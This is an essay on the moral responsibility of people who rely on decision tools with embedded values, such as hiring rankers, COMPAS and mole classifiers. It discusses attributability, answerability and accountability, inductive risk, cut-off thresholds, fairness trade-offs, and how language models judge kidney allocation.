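# Accountability gaps when people decide with tools whose values they have not endorsed

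## Three ways of being responsible for a decision

A decision tool is software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends and leaves the final decision to a person. Programmers built the first ones in the 1960s, and many fields now use ones based on machine learning. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives several examples. American courts use COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk of repeated gender-based violence, and armed forces have used Lavender and Maven to propose targets. In each case, a judge, police officer or soldier formally makes the decision.

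Decision tools have embedded values, which are judgements about what matters and how much, such as how far a gap in a CV should count against an applicant or how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one cancer early. The person who signs the decision may not know these values, and might reject them if she did. An accountability gap exists when it would not be fair to blame or sanction anyone, or make anyone pay, for a decision or its harm. Whether decision tools produce such gaps depends a good deal on what "responsible" means, and the word has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse.

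### Susan and the ranking tool

*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) describes a hypothetical recruiter, Susan, who works for a large company and has a great many applications for one job. On her own, she would judge candidates by what she values on the company's behalf. She aims for gender balance and diversity but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes signs of a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. Because she has to decide quickly, she uses a tool that ranks the applications by useful skills and recommends promising candidates. She understands fairly well how the tool works. But she follows its suggestions even though she cannot see in detail, or easily change, how it weighs work experience against education, other skills and small details in a résumé, or how a declared commitment to gender balance and diversity affects the ranking.

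Susan is the operator, the person who uses the tool and formally makes the decision. Her company is the deployer, which chose the tool and put it to use. The developer is the person or firm that built the software, and Zeiser says little about them. The applicants are subject to the decision but chose no part of the process.

Susan's tool recommends an action. So does another of Zeiser's examples, a neural network that uses physicians' past decisions to predict which therapy a clinician would choose for a breast cancer patient. A doctor can read its probabilities as scores for the options. Other tools only describe or predict. Software that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous leaves the doctor to decide whether to remove it, monitor it or forgo treatment, and two doctors who both trust the output can choose differently without either misreading it. COMPAS produces a risk score but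 does not recommend a sentence. The distinction depends partly on how a tool is used, because a recruiter who rejects everyone below a set score has turned a description into a recommendation. Tools that only describe or predict also have embedded values, since someone had to decide what to measure and which errors to tolerate.

Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons differ because they act without waiting for a person to decide. When a test vehicle operated by Uber killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, people asked whether to hold responsible the designers, the engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed the car onto public roads, or Uber itself. Nobody thought that any of them had personally performed the car's movements. Philosophers developed most of their ideas about responsibility gaps by thinking about such machines, so they mainly asked whom to blame. In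 Susan's case there is an obvious human decision-maker, and Zeiser thinks we first need to ask whether the decision was really hers.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Kozlovski describes a hiring case, with no software involved, that helps to distinguish three meanings of "responsible". Herbert, a human resources executive, interviews and ranks the candidates himself, offers the job to Abigail and turns down April. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds Herbert responsible for discrimination. The panel may mean that the decision expressed Herbert's own values and showed him to be a man who discriminates. It may mean that he is the one who has to explain the choice, because he did the interviews and the ranking. Or it may mean that he knew enough, and had enough control, to deserve blame or a penalty. Because Herbert did everything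 himself, all three can be true of him at once, which makes it easy to miss that they are separate findings.

Philosophers call the sense of responsibility that concerns Herbert's values "attributability". In this sense, a decision belongs to the person whose values it expresses. Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability in a 1996 essay replying to Susan Wolf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Wolf had argued that tracing an act to what a person values yields only a superficial sort of responsibility. Watson answered that it can disclose someone's "fundamental evaluative orientation", which is a serious matter. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) gives an example. One woman steps on a man's foot because somebody pushed her, and another does it because she wants to hurt him. The pain is the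 same, but only the second woman's act warrants calling her cruel. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte point out that calling her cruel leaves open whether she deserves punishment or owes anybody an explanation.

Accountability, Watson's other "face" of responsibility, means that others may fairly blame a person, sanction her or make her repair the harm. Blame and sanctions hurt, so they raise a question of fairness that does not arise when we ask only what an act expresses. Watson considers a man whose "squalid circumstances" made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for the standards others hold him to. His cruelty is still his own, but it may be unfair to blame him fully for it.

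David Shoemaker added answerability, which means that others can ask a person to explain and justify what she did. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), he argues that a complete theory needs all three conceptions. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability assesses a person's character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for others. In one of his cases, a serial killer's mother cannot stop caring for her son although she judges him worthless. Her love reflects on who she is, so it is attributable to her, but Shoemaker thinks it isn't based on reasons she could offer in its defence.

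The word "answerable" is ambiguous, which causes trouble in cases like Susan's. Some writers mean that others may properly demand reasons from a person, while others, including Zeiser, mean that she is able to give them. A rejected applicant can ask Susan why he didn't get the job. She can reply that the tool ranked him fortieth, which explains the decision but doesn't justify it. Susan is therefore answerable in the first sense but not the second.

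Failing to meet it does not settle whether she deserves blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on systems that act for people, explains that a responsible person first owes an answer for what she did, and is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it.

In ordinary office life, with or without software, different people can be responsible for the same decision in different senses. When a manager takes the blame for an employee's bad decision, the manager is accountable, but the decision expressed the employee's judgement, and the employee is probably the one who can explain the reasons. Zeiser also describes an operator who relied on a black-box system, whose workings she cannot inspect, when she should have known better. She cannot explain the decision but may still deserve blame for negligence. *When No One Owns the Judgment*, another 2026 paper,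 suggests that institutions select certain decisions and require, for each, someone who can give the reasons, stands behind the result, answers objections and sees that mistakes are corrected. One person would then hold all three kinds of responsibility for those decisions, as Herbert did without trying.

Smith (2012) rejects this division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply that borrows Shoemaker's title. She argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, a person is responsible for whatever reflects her evaluative judgements, because it makes sense to ask her to justify those things, but not, for example, her height. Smith does not count attributability without answerability as responsibility. Obsessive-compulsive disorder, for instance, explains much of what a sufferer does, but people do not hold her responsible for it. Smith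 treats accountability as answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others.

Much of the argument about accountability concerns two of Shoemaker's stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, though she dislikes them and keeps dropping hints, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker sees two kinds of responsibility here, while Smith sees one kind, with failures that differ in seriousness. Smith imagines Martha finally losing her temper about the carnations. George has not changed, so it would be odd if he had become responsible in a new sense. Her argument seems right as far as it goes. The two are closer to a stalemate over another example, the serial killer's mother, and Smith says she sees no way to settle it by trading examples.

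Whether answerability is the only kind of responsibility matters less for decision tools than one might expect. Smith's test, applied to Susan, covers her choice to rely on the ranking. It probably also covers her failure to ask about the weights, since Smith counts omissions that reflect what a person takes seriously. It does not obviously cover the weights themselves. So even someone who accepts only answerability has to ask which of the values in the decision were Susan's in order to determine what she must answer for. Smith also allows that legal punishment may have conditions of its own.

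### Answering to a forum

Scholars of public administration use "accountability" in a more institutional sense. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on European government, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain what he did and defend it. The forum may question him and then judge his conduct, and he may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose any, but Bovens thinks that without the possibility of consequences, the process is only a non-committal handover of information. Publishing information is not enough either, if no particular forum examines it.

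Susan could face several forums: her manager, an internal auditor, a court hearing a discrimination claim. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because each forum applies its own criteria. A forum faces the reverse, the problem of many hands, when so many people contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. One solution is to treat the organisation itself as the actor, so that a court can deal with Susan's company without first working out each employee's part. Another is to call the people in charge to account first. The manager who takes the blame for an employee is following this hierarchical route, and may then call the employee to account internally.

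Bovens's definition of accountability includes answerability, since explaining is part of the relationship. The definition tests whether an accountability arrangement exists, and he assesses the quality of the arrangement separately. A company could name Susan as the person who answers to the auditors for every ranking and give the auditors power to question and discipline her. This would fully satisfy the definition even if she still could not explain the weights. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), which applies Bovens to work done with AI, notes that organisations can hold people accountable for a process whose design they cannot alter. Whether that is fair is a question about accountability in Watson's sense.

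### Knowledge, control and what a gap is

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone fairly. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise in a way that mattered. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the knowledge condition with a story about a gym. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what might follow, and (though some dispute this one) the fact that he had an alternative. If he took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. On most views, he loses that excuse if his ignorance is his own fault, for example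 because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button.

Susan knows that she is rejecting people, but suppose she does not know that the tool marks down career breaks, and therefore mothers. If she could have learned this by reading the documentation or checking a sample of rejected applications, and did not bother, she is like John under the warning sign. If the developer kept the weights secret and nothing in the results looked odd, she has a much better excuse. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, would excuse her more readily. They argue that a person is to blame for her ignorance only if she earlier did wrong, knowingly, in letting herself stay ignorant. Few people ever do that, so the argument could excuse a large share of ordinary wrongdoing, and its critics take this as a reason to reject one of its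 premises.

Control is harder to define. The traditional test is whether the person could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this test in 1969 with a story in which Black is ready to make Jones perform a certain action but never has to, because Jones does it for his own reasons. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that the control needed for responsibility depends on whether the process behind the action responds to reasons, so that good enough reasons against the action could have led the person to act differently. By that standard, Susan's power to overrule the ranking gives her less control than it seems to, because she lacks knowledge. She can reject any suggestion, but if she cannot see the reasons against it, she has little to respond to.

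A "responsibility gap" is a case in which it seems that someone should bear some kind of responsibility, but no one qualifies. Altehenger and colleagues observe that writers have different kinds in mind, with some asking who could deserve punishment and others who is obliged to explain. An attributability gap, Zeiser's subject, arises when the values that shaped a decision are not those of the person who made it, because she never endorsed them. An answerability gap arises when someone is owed a justification and nobody can give it. An accountability gap arises when everyone who might be blamed fails the knowledge condition or the control condition, though philosophers dispute whether this ever happens.

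One kind of gap can exist without the others. If Susan's company agreed in advance to take the blame for whatever the tool led its recruiters to do, and to compensate anyone wronged, a rejected applicant could complain to the company and seek compensation from it. But the ranking would still be based on weights that Susan had never seen.

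## How values get into a decision tool

The weights that Susan never saw came from choices people made while building her tool. They decided what "useful skills" meant, which past applications to learn from, and what to do with a candidate when the data left them unsure. Choices like these affect who gets an interview, but most of them look technical up close, and a programmer can make several in an afternoon without thinking of any as a moral question.

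### What to predict, and what to measure instead

A developer must first decide what the tool should predict. Court tools usually predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) objects to that choice, arguing that the central ethical dispute over risk assessment concerns its purpose and not just its bias or accuracy. A probation office could instead ask who would benefit most from support. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that American federal courts have an instrument, the PCRA, for roughly this purpose, so a high score may bring a person something closer to a benefit than a penalty. A false alarm then wastes a place on a programme, whereas at a sentencing hearing it could add months to someone's time in prison.

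*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2025) describes a supplier who plans a delivery route by hand. She tries to keep the route short but can't explore every possibility, so it has some slack, and drivers can adapt their day a little. Software that minimises distance removes the slack and makes the driver's day harder, which the supplier may never have wanted. Analysts who know how to find the shortest route tend to treat a routing problem as a search for the shortest route, and they seldom include preferences such as where the driver would like to stop for lunch. The paper also describes a case in which analysts proposed a bonus scheme that paid money, only because they had not thought of anything else. The workers rejected it and accepted one that paid free time.

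Developers often find that nobody has recorded the outcome they want a tool to predict. Courts don't know about every crime, but they do know who gets arrested again. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes the recidivism that risk tools predict as "future arrest". If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will have more arrests for the same conduct, and a tool that learns from arrests will give them higher scores.

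The best-known case of a bad stand-in comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that health systems used to pick out patients who needed extra help with complex conditions. The developer had trained the software to predict costs, because illness is hard to measure and insurers record what every patient costs. But American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

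The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs quite well, so it would have suited an insurer drawing up a budget. But a hospital that used the score to measure need treated patients on whom the health system had spent little as if they needed little care. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer to test a target that combined costs with a measure of health, and the bias fell by 84%.

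### Whose data

A tool's behaviour also depends on which people are in its data. Zeiser cites a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru of commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs made more errors on darker faces than on lighter ones and did worst on darker-skinned women, largely because of unrepresentative training data. Repairing such data requires a value judgement about what they should represent, even if the original gap came from carelessness. A developer collecting photographs of moles could match the population of one country, include equal numbers of each skin type, or take extra photographs of people whom doctors have diagnosed badly in the past. Each option would produce a different tool, and the developer can't choose among them on statistical grounds alone.

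Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, makes this argument about machine learning in general. He holds that such systems are value-laden in much the way human decisions are, because designing them requires trade-offs that reflect values. As Zeiser reports his position, even a developer who wants to do better than the makers of those face classifiers has no neutral way to organise data, and must take a view on past wrongs, present prejudice and what counts as adequate diversity.

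### How much evidence is enough

Even with good data, a developer is uncertain about individual cases and has to decide how much certainty to require. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that this kind of decision involves ethics. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

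Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965. Statisticians deal with it by choosing a significance level. At the 5% level, a researcher accepts a one-in-twenty chance of seeing an effect when there is none. Rudner quotes a concession in a textbook of his day that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

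*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) examines such a choice in tests of dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. Toxicologists dose rats for two years and compare their cancers with those of undosed rats. A strict standard of significance produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so dioxins look safer than they are and regulators allow too much of them. A lax standard has the opposite effect, and industry pays for unnecessary precautions. In a given experiment, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Using more rats would reduce both, but a study with 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

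Douglas extends the argument to stages of research well before anyone accepts a hypothesis. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that became central to American regulation. Pathologists had counted the tumours on slides of female rats' livers. The Environmental Protection Agency had a second pathologist read the slides in 1980, and a panel of seven read them again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave three different counts. The panel used a new classification system meant to make matters clearer, but its members still disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

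A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and one who calls them all malignant will raise false alarms. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally keep such leanings from distorting the comparison, but it could not fully do so here because the livers of the most heavily dosed rats showed other signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognise.

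Software that classifies moles learns from photographs that doctors have labelled, so it learns to treat borderline cases as they did. If those doctors preferred a false alarm to a miss, the tool will give higher probabilities of cancer than if they had preferred a miss to a false alarm. This happens before anyone discusses what the tool should do with its probabilities, and a dermatologist who buys it is unlikely to hear about it.

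### Where to set the cut-off

Many tools use a cut-off to turn a probability into a label, such as "suspicious" or "high risk". The right cut-off follows from how bad each of the two possible errors is. Let p be the probability that a mole is cancerous, C_FP the harm from a false alarm (a needless biopsy), and C_FN the harm from a miss (an untreated cancer). Both harms are relative to getting the case right.

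If the tool flags the mole, it makes a mistake only when the mole is harmless, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of flagging is therefore (1 − p) × C_FP. If the tool doesn't flag the mole, it makes a mistake when the mole is cancerous, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, sets out the standard rule for such choices, which is to take the option with the better expected value. Flagging is the better option when

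p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the tool should flag a mole when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The cut-off for labelling a mole "suspicious" depends only on how bad a missed cancer is relative to a needless biopsy. If one developer thinks a missed cancer is 20 times as bad, her cut-off is a 1/21 chance of cancer, or about 4.8%. If another thinks it is 5 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/6, or about 16.7%. Suppose both tools examine the same mole and estimate a 10% chance of cancer. The first displays "suspicious" and the second displays "benign", only because their developers weighed the two errors differently. Neither tool recommends an action, but a doctor who reads "benign" and sends the patient home has acted on the second developer's opinion of how bad it is to miss a cancer.

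The formula also works in reverse. A cut-off of t makes sense only if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. At 50%, a common default in classification software, the ratio is 1. A programmer who leaves the default in place has built a tool on the assumption that an untreated cancer is no worse than an unnecessary biopsy, which she probably doesn't believe.

Such a calculation can settle only so much, because it requires accurate probabilities and someone has to put very different harms on one scale. Jeffrey thought numbers for harms and benefits were even harder to justify than probabilities, and he did not address the problem. Chouldechova cites criminal justice studies that rate a miss as anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio of 2.6 implies a cut-off of about 28%, and a ratio of 15 implies about 6%. In the Florida data she uses, 39% of white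 defendants and 51% of Black defendants reoffended within two years, so a court with a 6% cut-off would probably label nearly everyone high-risk. A judge who saw that result might well reject the ratio, but she would first have to know that the cut-off was based on it.

### COMPAS and the choice of a fairness test

The dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used by courts, arose from different views of fairness, and both sides were right about the numbers. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have received a low-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing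 for both groups, because high-scoring Black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate.

Chouldechova analysed the records ProPublica had released on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both claims. ProPublica had counted scores above 4 out of 10 as high-risk. Some critics thought 7 was a fairer cut-off, but she found large differences in error rates at both.

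A score is "calibrated" if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. It has equal error rates if every group has the same proportion of false alarms among people who don't reoffend and the same proportion of misses among people who do. A score can meet one standard without meeting the other. In a simple example, a tool gives one of two scores, high or low, to each person in two groups of 100. In both groups, 60% of those who score high reoffend, as do 20% of those who score low, so the tool is calibrated.

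| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score high | 75 people, of whom 45 reoffend | 25 people, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Score low | 25 people, of whom 5 reoffend | 75 people, of whom 15 reoffend |
| False alarms among those who don't reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Misses among those who reoffend | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely to get a high score as those in group B. The developer could make group B's error rates match group A's by giving high scores to 27 of group B's 30 reoffenders and 42 of its other 70 members. But then only 39% of the people with high scores in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A, so the same high score would indicate a different risk in each group.

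Chouldechova proves that no cleverer tool can avoid the problem. She relates four quantities: the base rate p, which is the proportion of a group who reoffend; the proportion of high scorers who reoffend (PPV); the false alarm rate (FPR); and the miss rate (FNR). Simple counting shows that

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV, as Northpointe wanted, and the same miss rate, then the last two terms are equal for both groups. If their base rates differ, their false alarm rates must differ too, unless the tool's high scores are never wrong. With the Florida base rates of 51% and 39%, the false alarm rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

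Kleinberg and his co-authors prove a similar result for calibrated scores, with or without a cut-off. They consider two conditions: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. A calibrated score can meet both conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so a judge who estimates risk in her head faces the same conflict.

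Both standards have merit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when a score is not calibrated, a judge who knows this has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. On the other hand, unequal false alarm rates burden people who were never going to reoffend. Chouldechova calculates that burden for a court that gives high scorers one fixed penalty and low scorers a lighter one. If the penalties were twelve months and two months, people in group A who would never have reoffended would serve, on average, about four and a half months more than their counterparts in group B.

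Choosing between the standards means deciding which of these complaints is more serious, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical idea, not a statistical one. Biddle, who also examines *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judgment on the use of COMPAS, concludes that the designers of such tools make value judgements with serious consequences, which sometimes fall more heavily on one group. A judge who uses COMPAS gets a number from people who have already chosen between the standards. Without software, she would also have to favour one kind of fairness, probably without noticing, but she would be making the choice herself.

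### Language models

Hospitals and companies increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give advice on cases. These models have no single cut-off that anyone could inspect. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, from which it learns patterns of moral judgement. Human raters then compare sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. The opinions of the writers, raters and drafters all affect the result, and it is hard even for the developer to work out how much each group contributed. So researchers mostly study a model's values by giving it cases and recording its answers.

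Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested how 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families would allocate scarce medical treatment. Seven could run with or without an extended reasoning step, which made 19 configurations. Each model read about two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient A had no history of unhealthy behaviour. Patient B had drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly, and had either stopped or carried on after the diagnosis. The models rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible Patient B was for the behaviour, for the disease and for being denied the kidney. They also said whether the kidney should go to A, to B or to one of them at random. The researchers ran ten separate sessions for each condition. Human participants had answered the same questions in an earlier study.

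Human participants and the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, averaging 4.42 and 4.43. But most of the human participants gave the kidney to Patient A, while the models overwhelmingly chose to allocate it at random and rated it unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour. The models also lowered their responsibility ratings much more sharply than people did when Patient B had had no access to information about the risks.

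A disagreement like this may not fade as models improve. For most model families, the reasoning step brought the ratings of responsibility closer to the human ones but, if anything, pushed the allocations further towards chance. Hosseini and her co-authors take this as a sign of a stable moral position rather than a failure to think the case through. The position is respectable. Many people think that a doctor should not punish a patient for smoking, and a hospital's ethics committee might prefer the models' answer to the public's. But a committee that had asked for help with a waiting list would want to know that the tool's answer also took a position on this moral question.

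Asking a model what it values is not enough to learn which values shape its decisions. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), whose work Hosseini and colleagues cite, found that models' stated moral positions often differ from their decisions. Wording also matters. In the kidney cases, models were much less likely to call Patient B "at fault" for missing out than to call him "responsible", whereas the human participants hardly distinguished the two. Each model also tended to give the same answer across sessions, whereas a hundred people would have given a range of opinions.

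These findings all come from short written cases in which the model played a study participant. A model might respond differently to a real patient's file with a doctor's question attached. The researchers also ran versions about lung cancer and hip replacement and saw the same pattern across the models, but they had no human answers to compare with those results.

### Whether the tool itself is neutral

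Some people will object that a tool provides information, and that values come in only when somebody uses it. Jeffrey's reply to Rudner contains the most careful version of this objection. He argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that whoever has to act can then weigh the consequences. In his example, how sure we need to be that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, which the hypothesis does not specify.

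Jeffrey's proposal is quite practical for software. The mole classifier would display "10%" instead of "suspicious" or "benign", and the doctor would apply her own cut-off, perhaps a lower one for a patient with a family history of melanoma. This would remove one important embedded value from the tool. It would also let users choose a cut-off suited to the decision they are making. A court deciding whom to lock up has reason to use a different cut-off from a probation office deciding whom to help.

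Rudner anticipated the objection. He says that reporting a probability of 10% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 10%, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. This seems too quick, because someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without accepting any hypothesis about her own confidence. Douglas argues, more convincingly, that scientists take many of the risks before there is any probability to report. The people who examined the rats' livers had already decided how to classify borderline growths, and a regulator who saw only the totals could not undo those decisions. Similarly, a doctor who sees "10%" cannot tell how the labellers treated doubtful moles. A hospital that ignored all the health-cost software's labels and set its own cut-off for the scores would still have been ranking patients by expense.

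The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that even an idealised learning algorithm, with no bias in its data or its engineers, could not be free of values. Data alone never determine what to conclude about new cases, so an algorithm needs further assumptions, such as a preference for simple patterns. Johnson doubts that anyone can separate the purely scientific assumptions from the social ones. Her example is a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials that ignored differences between male and female metabolism. Treating everyone as having a man's body was simpler, but women took doses that were too high.

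Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), thinks parts of this argument are hasty. He examines a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. They limited the number of adjustable settings because learning theory suggested that the program would then do better on digits it had not seen. They also designed it on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. These are reasons to expect the program to read digits correctly, and it would be a stretch to call them political. Yet Sterkenburg finds that other considerations enter as soon as anyone turns the theory into working software. LeCun's team, for example, did not train the program to minimise the number of mistakes, because their training method needed a smoother measure of error. They chose a convenient measure that the evidence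 did not require.

Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience counts as a value in the relevant sense. He also concedes that he has looked only at the learning algorithm, which is one part of a larger process. This limit matters a good deal for decision tools, because Susan uses a product in which someone has also chosen the target, the data and the cut-off. It is much harder to doubt that those choices involve values.

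Justifying a 50% cut-off requires a value judgement, even if the programmer who left it there made none. A defender of neutrality could object that a value judgement needs somebody to make it, but Sterkenburg borrows a distinction between the reasons that move a person to do something and the reasons that would justify it. The programmer left the cut-off at 50% because the software came that way, which wouldn't help her if a patient's family asked her to justify it. She would have to argue that a missed cancer is no worse than a needless biopsy, which she doesn't believe, and perhaps nobody involved in making the tool ever has.

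## What it takes to endorse a tool's values

A person can endorse a value embedded in a tool even if nobody chose it. Suppose a dermatologist discovers the 50% cut-off in her mole classifier and believes that a missed cancer is no worse than a needless biopsy. That would be an odd view for a dermatologist, but the cut-off would now express her judgement even though she had no part in setting it. She has endorsed the value because she accepts it as her own reason for deciding and has enough insight to know what she is accepting. Philosophers have debated a similar question since the 1970s, mostly by asking when a desire that moves a person to act is really hers.

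### Making a motive one's own

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt compares three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. One hates the craving and fights it, but always loses. Another takes the drug without ever asking himself whether he wants to act on the craving. The third is delighted to be addicted, and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt explains the difference through "second-order volitions", which are desires about which of one's desires should lead to action. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to prevail, so he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moves him. The willing addict could not have resisted his craving either, but Frankfurt thinks he may be responsible for taking the drug because he has made the craving his own.

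An operator who thinks a ranking is wrong but has orders to follow it is a bit like an unwilling addict, and one who never wonders what lies behind the ranking is like an addict who never questions his craving. But an addict can feel his craving, whether he accepts, resists or ignores it. A recruiter cannot feel the weights in her software, so she has to find out about them before she can take any attitude toward them.

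Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), objected that second-order volitions are only more desires. If a man can be indifferent to which of his cravings wins, he can be just as indifferent to which of his desires about those cravings wins, and adding a third level would not help. Frankfurt had said that a decisive commitment ends the series, but Watson found this arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her.

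Watson distinguishes desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet while seeing nothing good in doing so. His values are the principles and ends he would defend in a calm moment, without deceiving himself. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it when he no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson treats that aversion as a product of the person's upbringing and not as one of his values, even though it sounds like a moral conviction. Recruiters pick up attitudes in the same way. One who winces at a gap in a CV may never have considered whether gaps matter.

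Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. She makes the process her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing what it produces as her doing. They also hold that responsibility depends on how she came to act in this way. A recruiter could own a process by treating the rankings she and her software produce as her doing, without agreeing with every weight in it. Fischer and Ravizza's account therefore seems better suited to showing that someone may fairly be criticized for a decision than to showing that it expressed her values.

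Work on implicit bias comes closest to the case of decision tools, because it concerns influences people don't know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but might still distrust feedback from women. Zeiser borrows an "endorsement intuition" about such people from the philosopher Robin Zheng. By this intuition, Frank's biased behaviour is clearly attributable to him if he would approve of the bias on discovering it, but may not be if he would be appalled.

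Zheng's test depends on what Frank would think if he knew about his bias. Zeiser sets a stricter test for operators, who must actually have had insight into what the tool's output rewards. The stricter test makes sense for tools. Frank's bias is already part of his psychology, so the only question is whether he would stand by it. But a hiring tool's weights are in software that somebody else wrote, and if a recruiter would have approved of them, that shows only that she and the developer think alike.

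### Compliance, coincidence and consent

Susan, the recruiter who relies on a ranking tool, might follow the ranking because her manager tells her to, which is compliance. She chooses the top candidate because of the instruction, and might choose differently if her manager withdrew it.

Susan might also agree with the tool by coincidence. Perhaps she would give skill a weight of 0.7, and the developer happened to pick 0.7. Frankfurt says that a person feels the lack of free will when he realises that the match between his will and what he wants it to be is "only a happy chance". Susan may never realise that her agreement is chance, but the difference between agreeing by chance and endorsing the weight would show if the developer changed it to 0.5 in next month's update. She would have a reason to object if she had known and endorsed the old weight, but if she had only happened to agree with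 it, she would go on signing the results.

Consent to use a tool is easy to mistake for endorsement of its values, because it is voluntary and often signed. Frankfurt describes a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero, though he has no idea what that is. Frankfurt treats the case as non-standard and points out that the admirer need not have the hero's desire at all. Similarly, a recruiter who trusts a software company this completely has an attitude toward the company but not toward the weights its software uses. The decision to trust the company is still her own, and others may criticise her for it.

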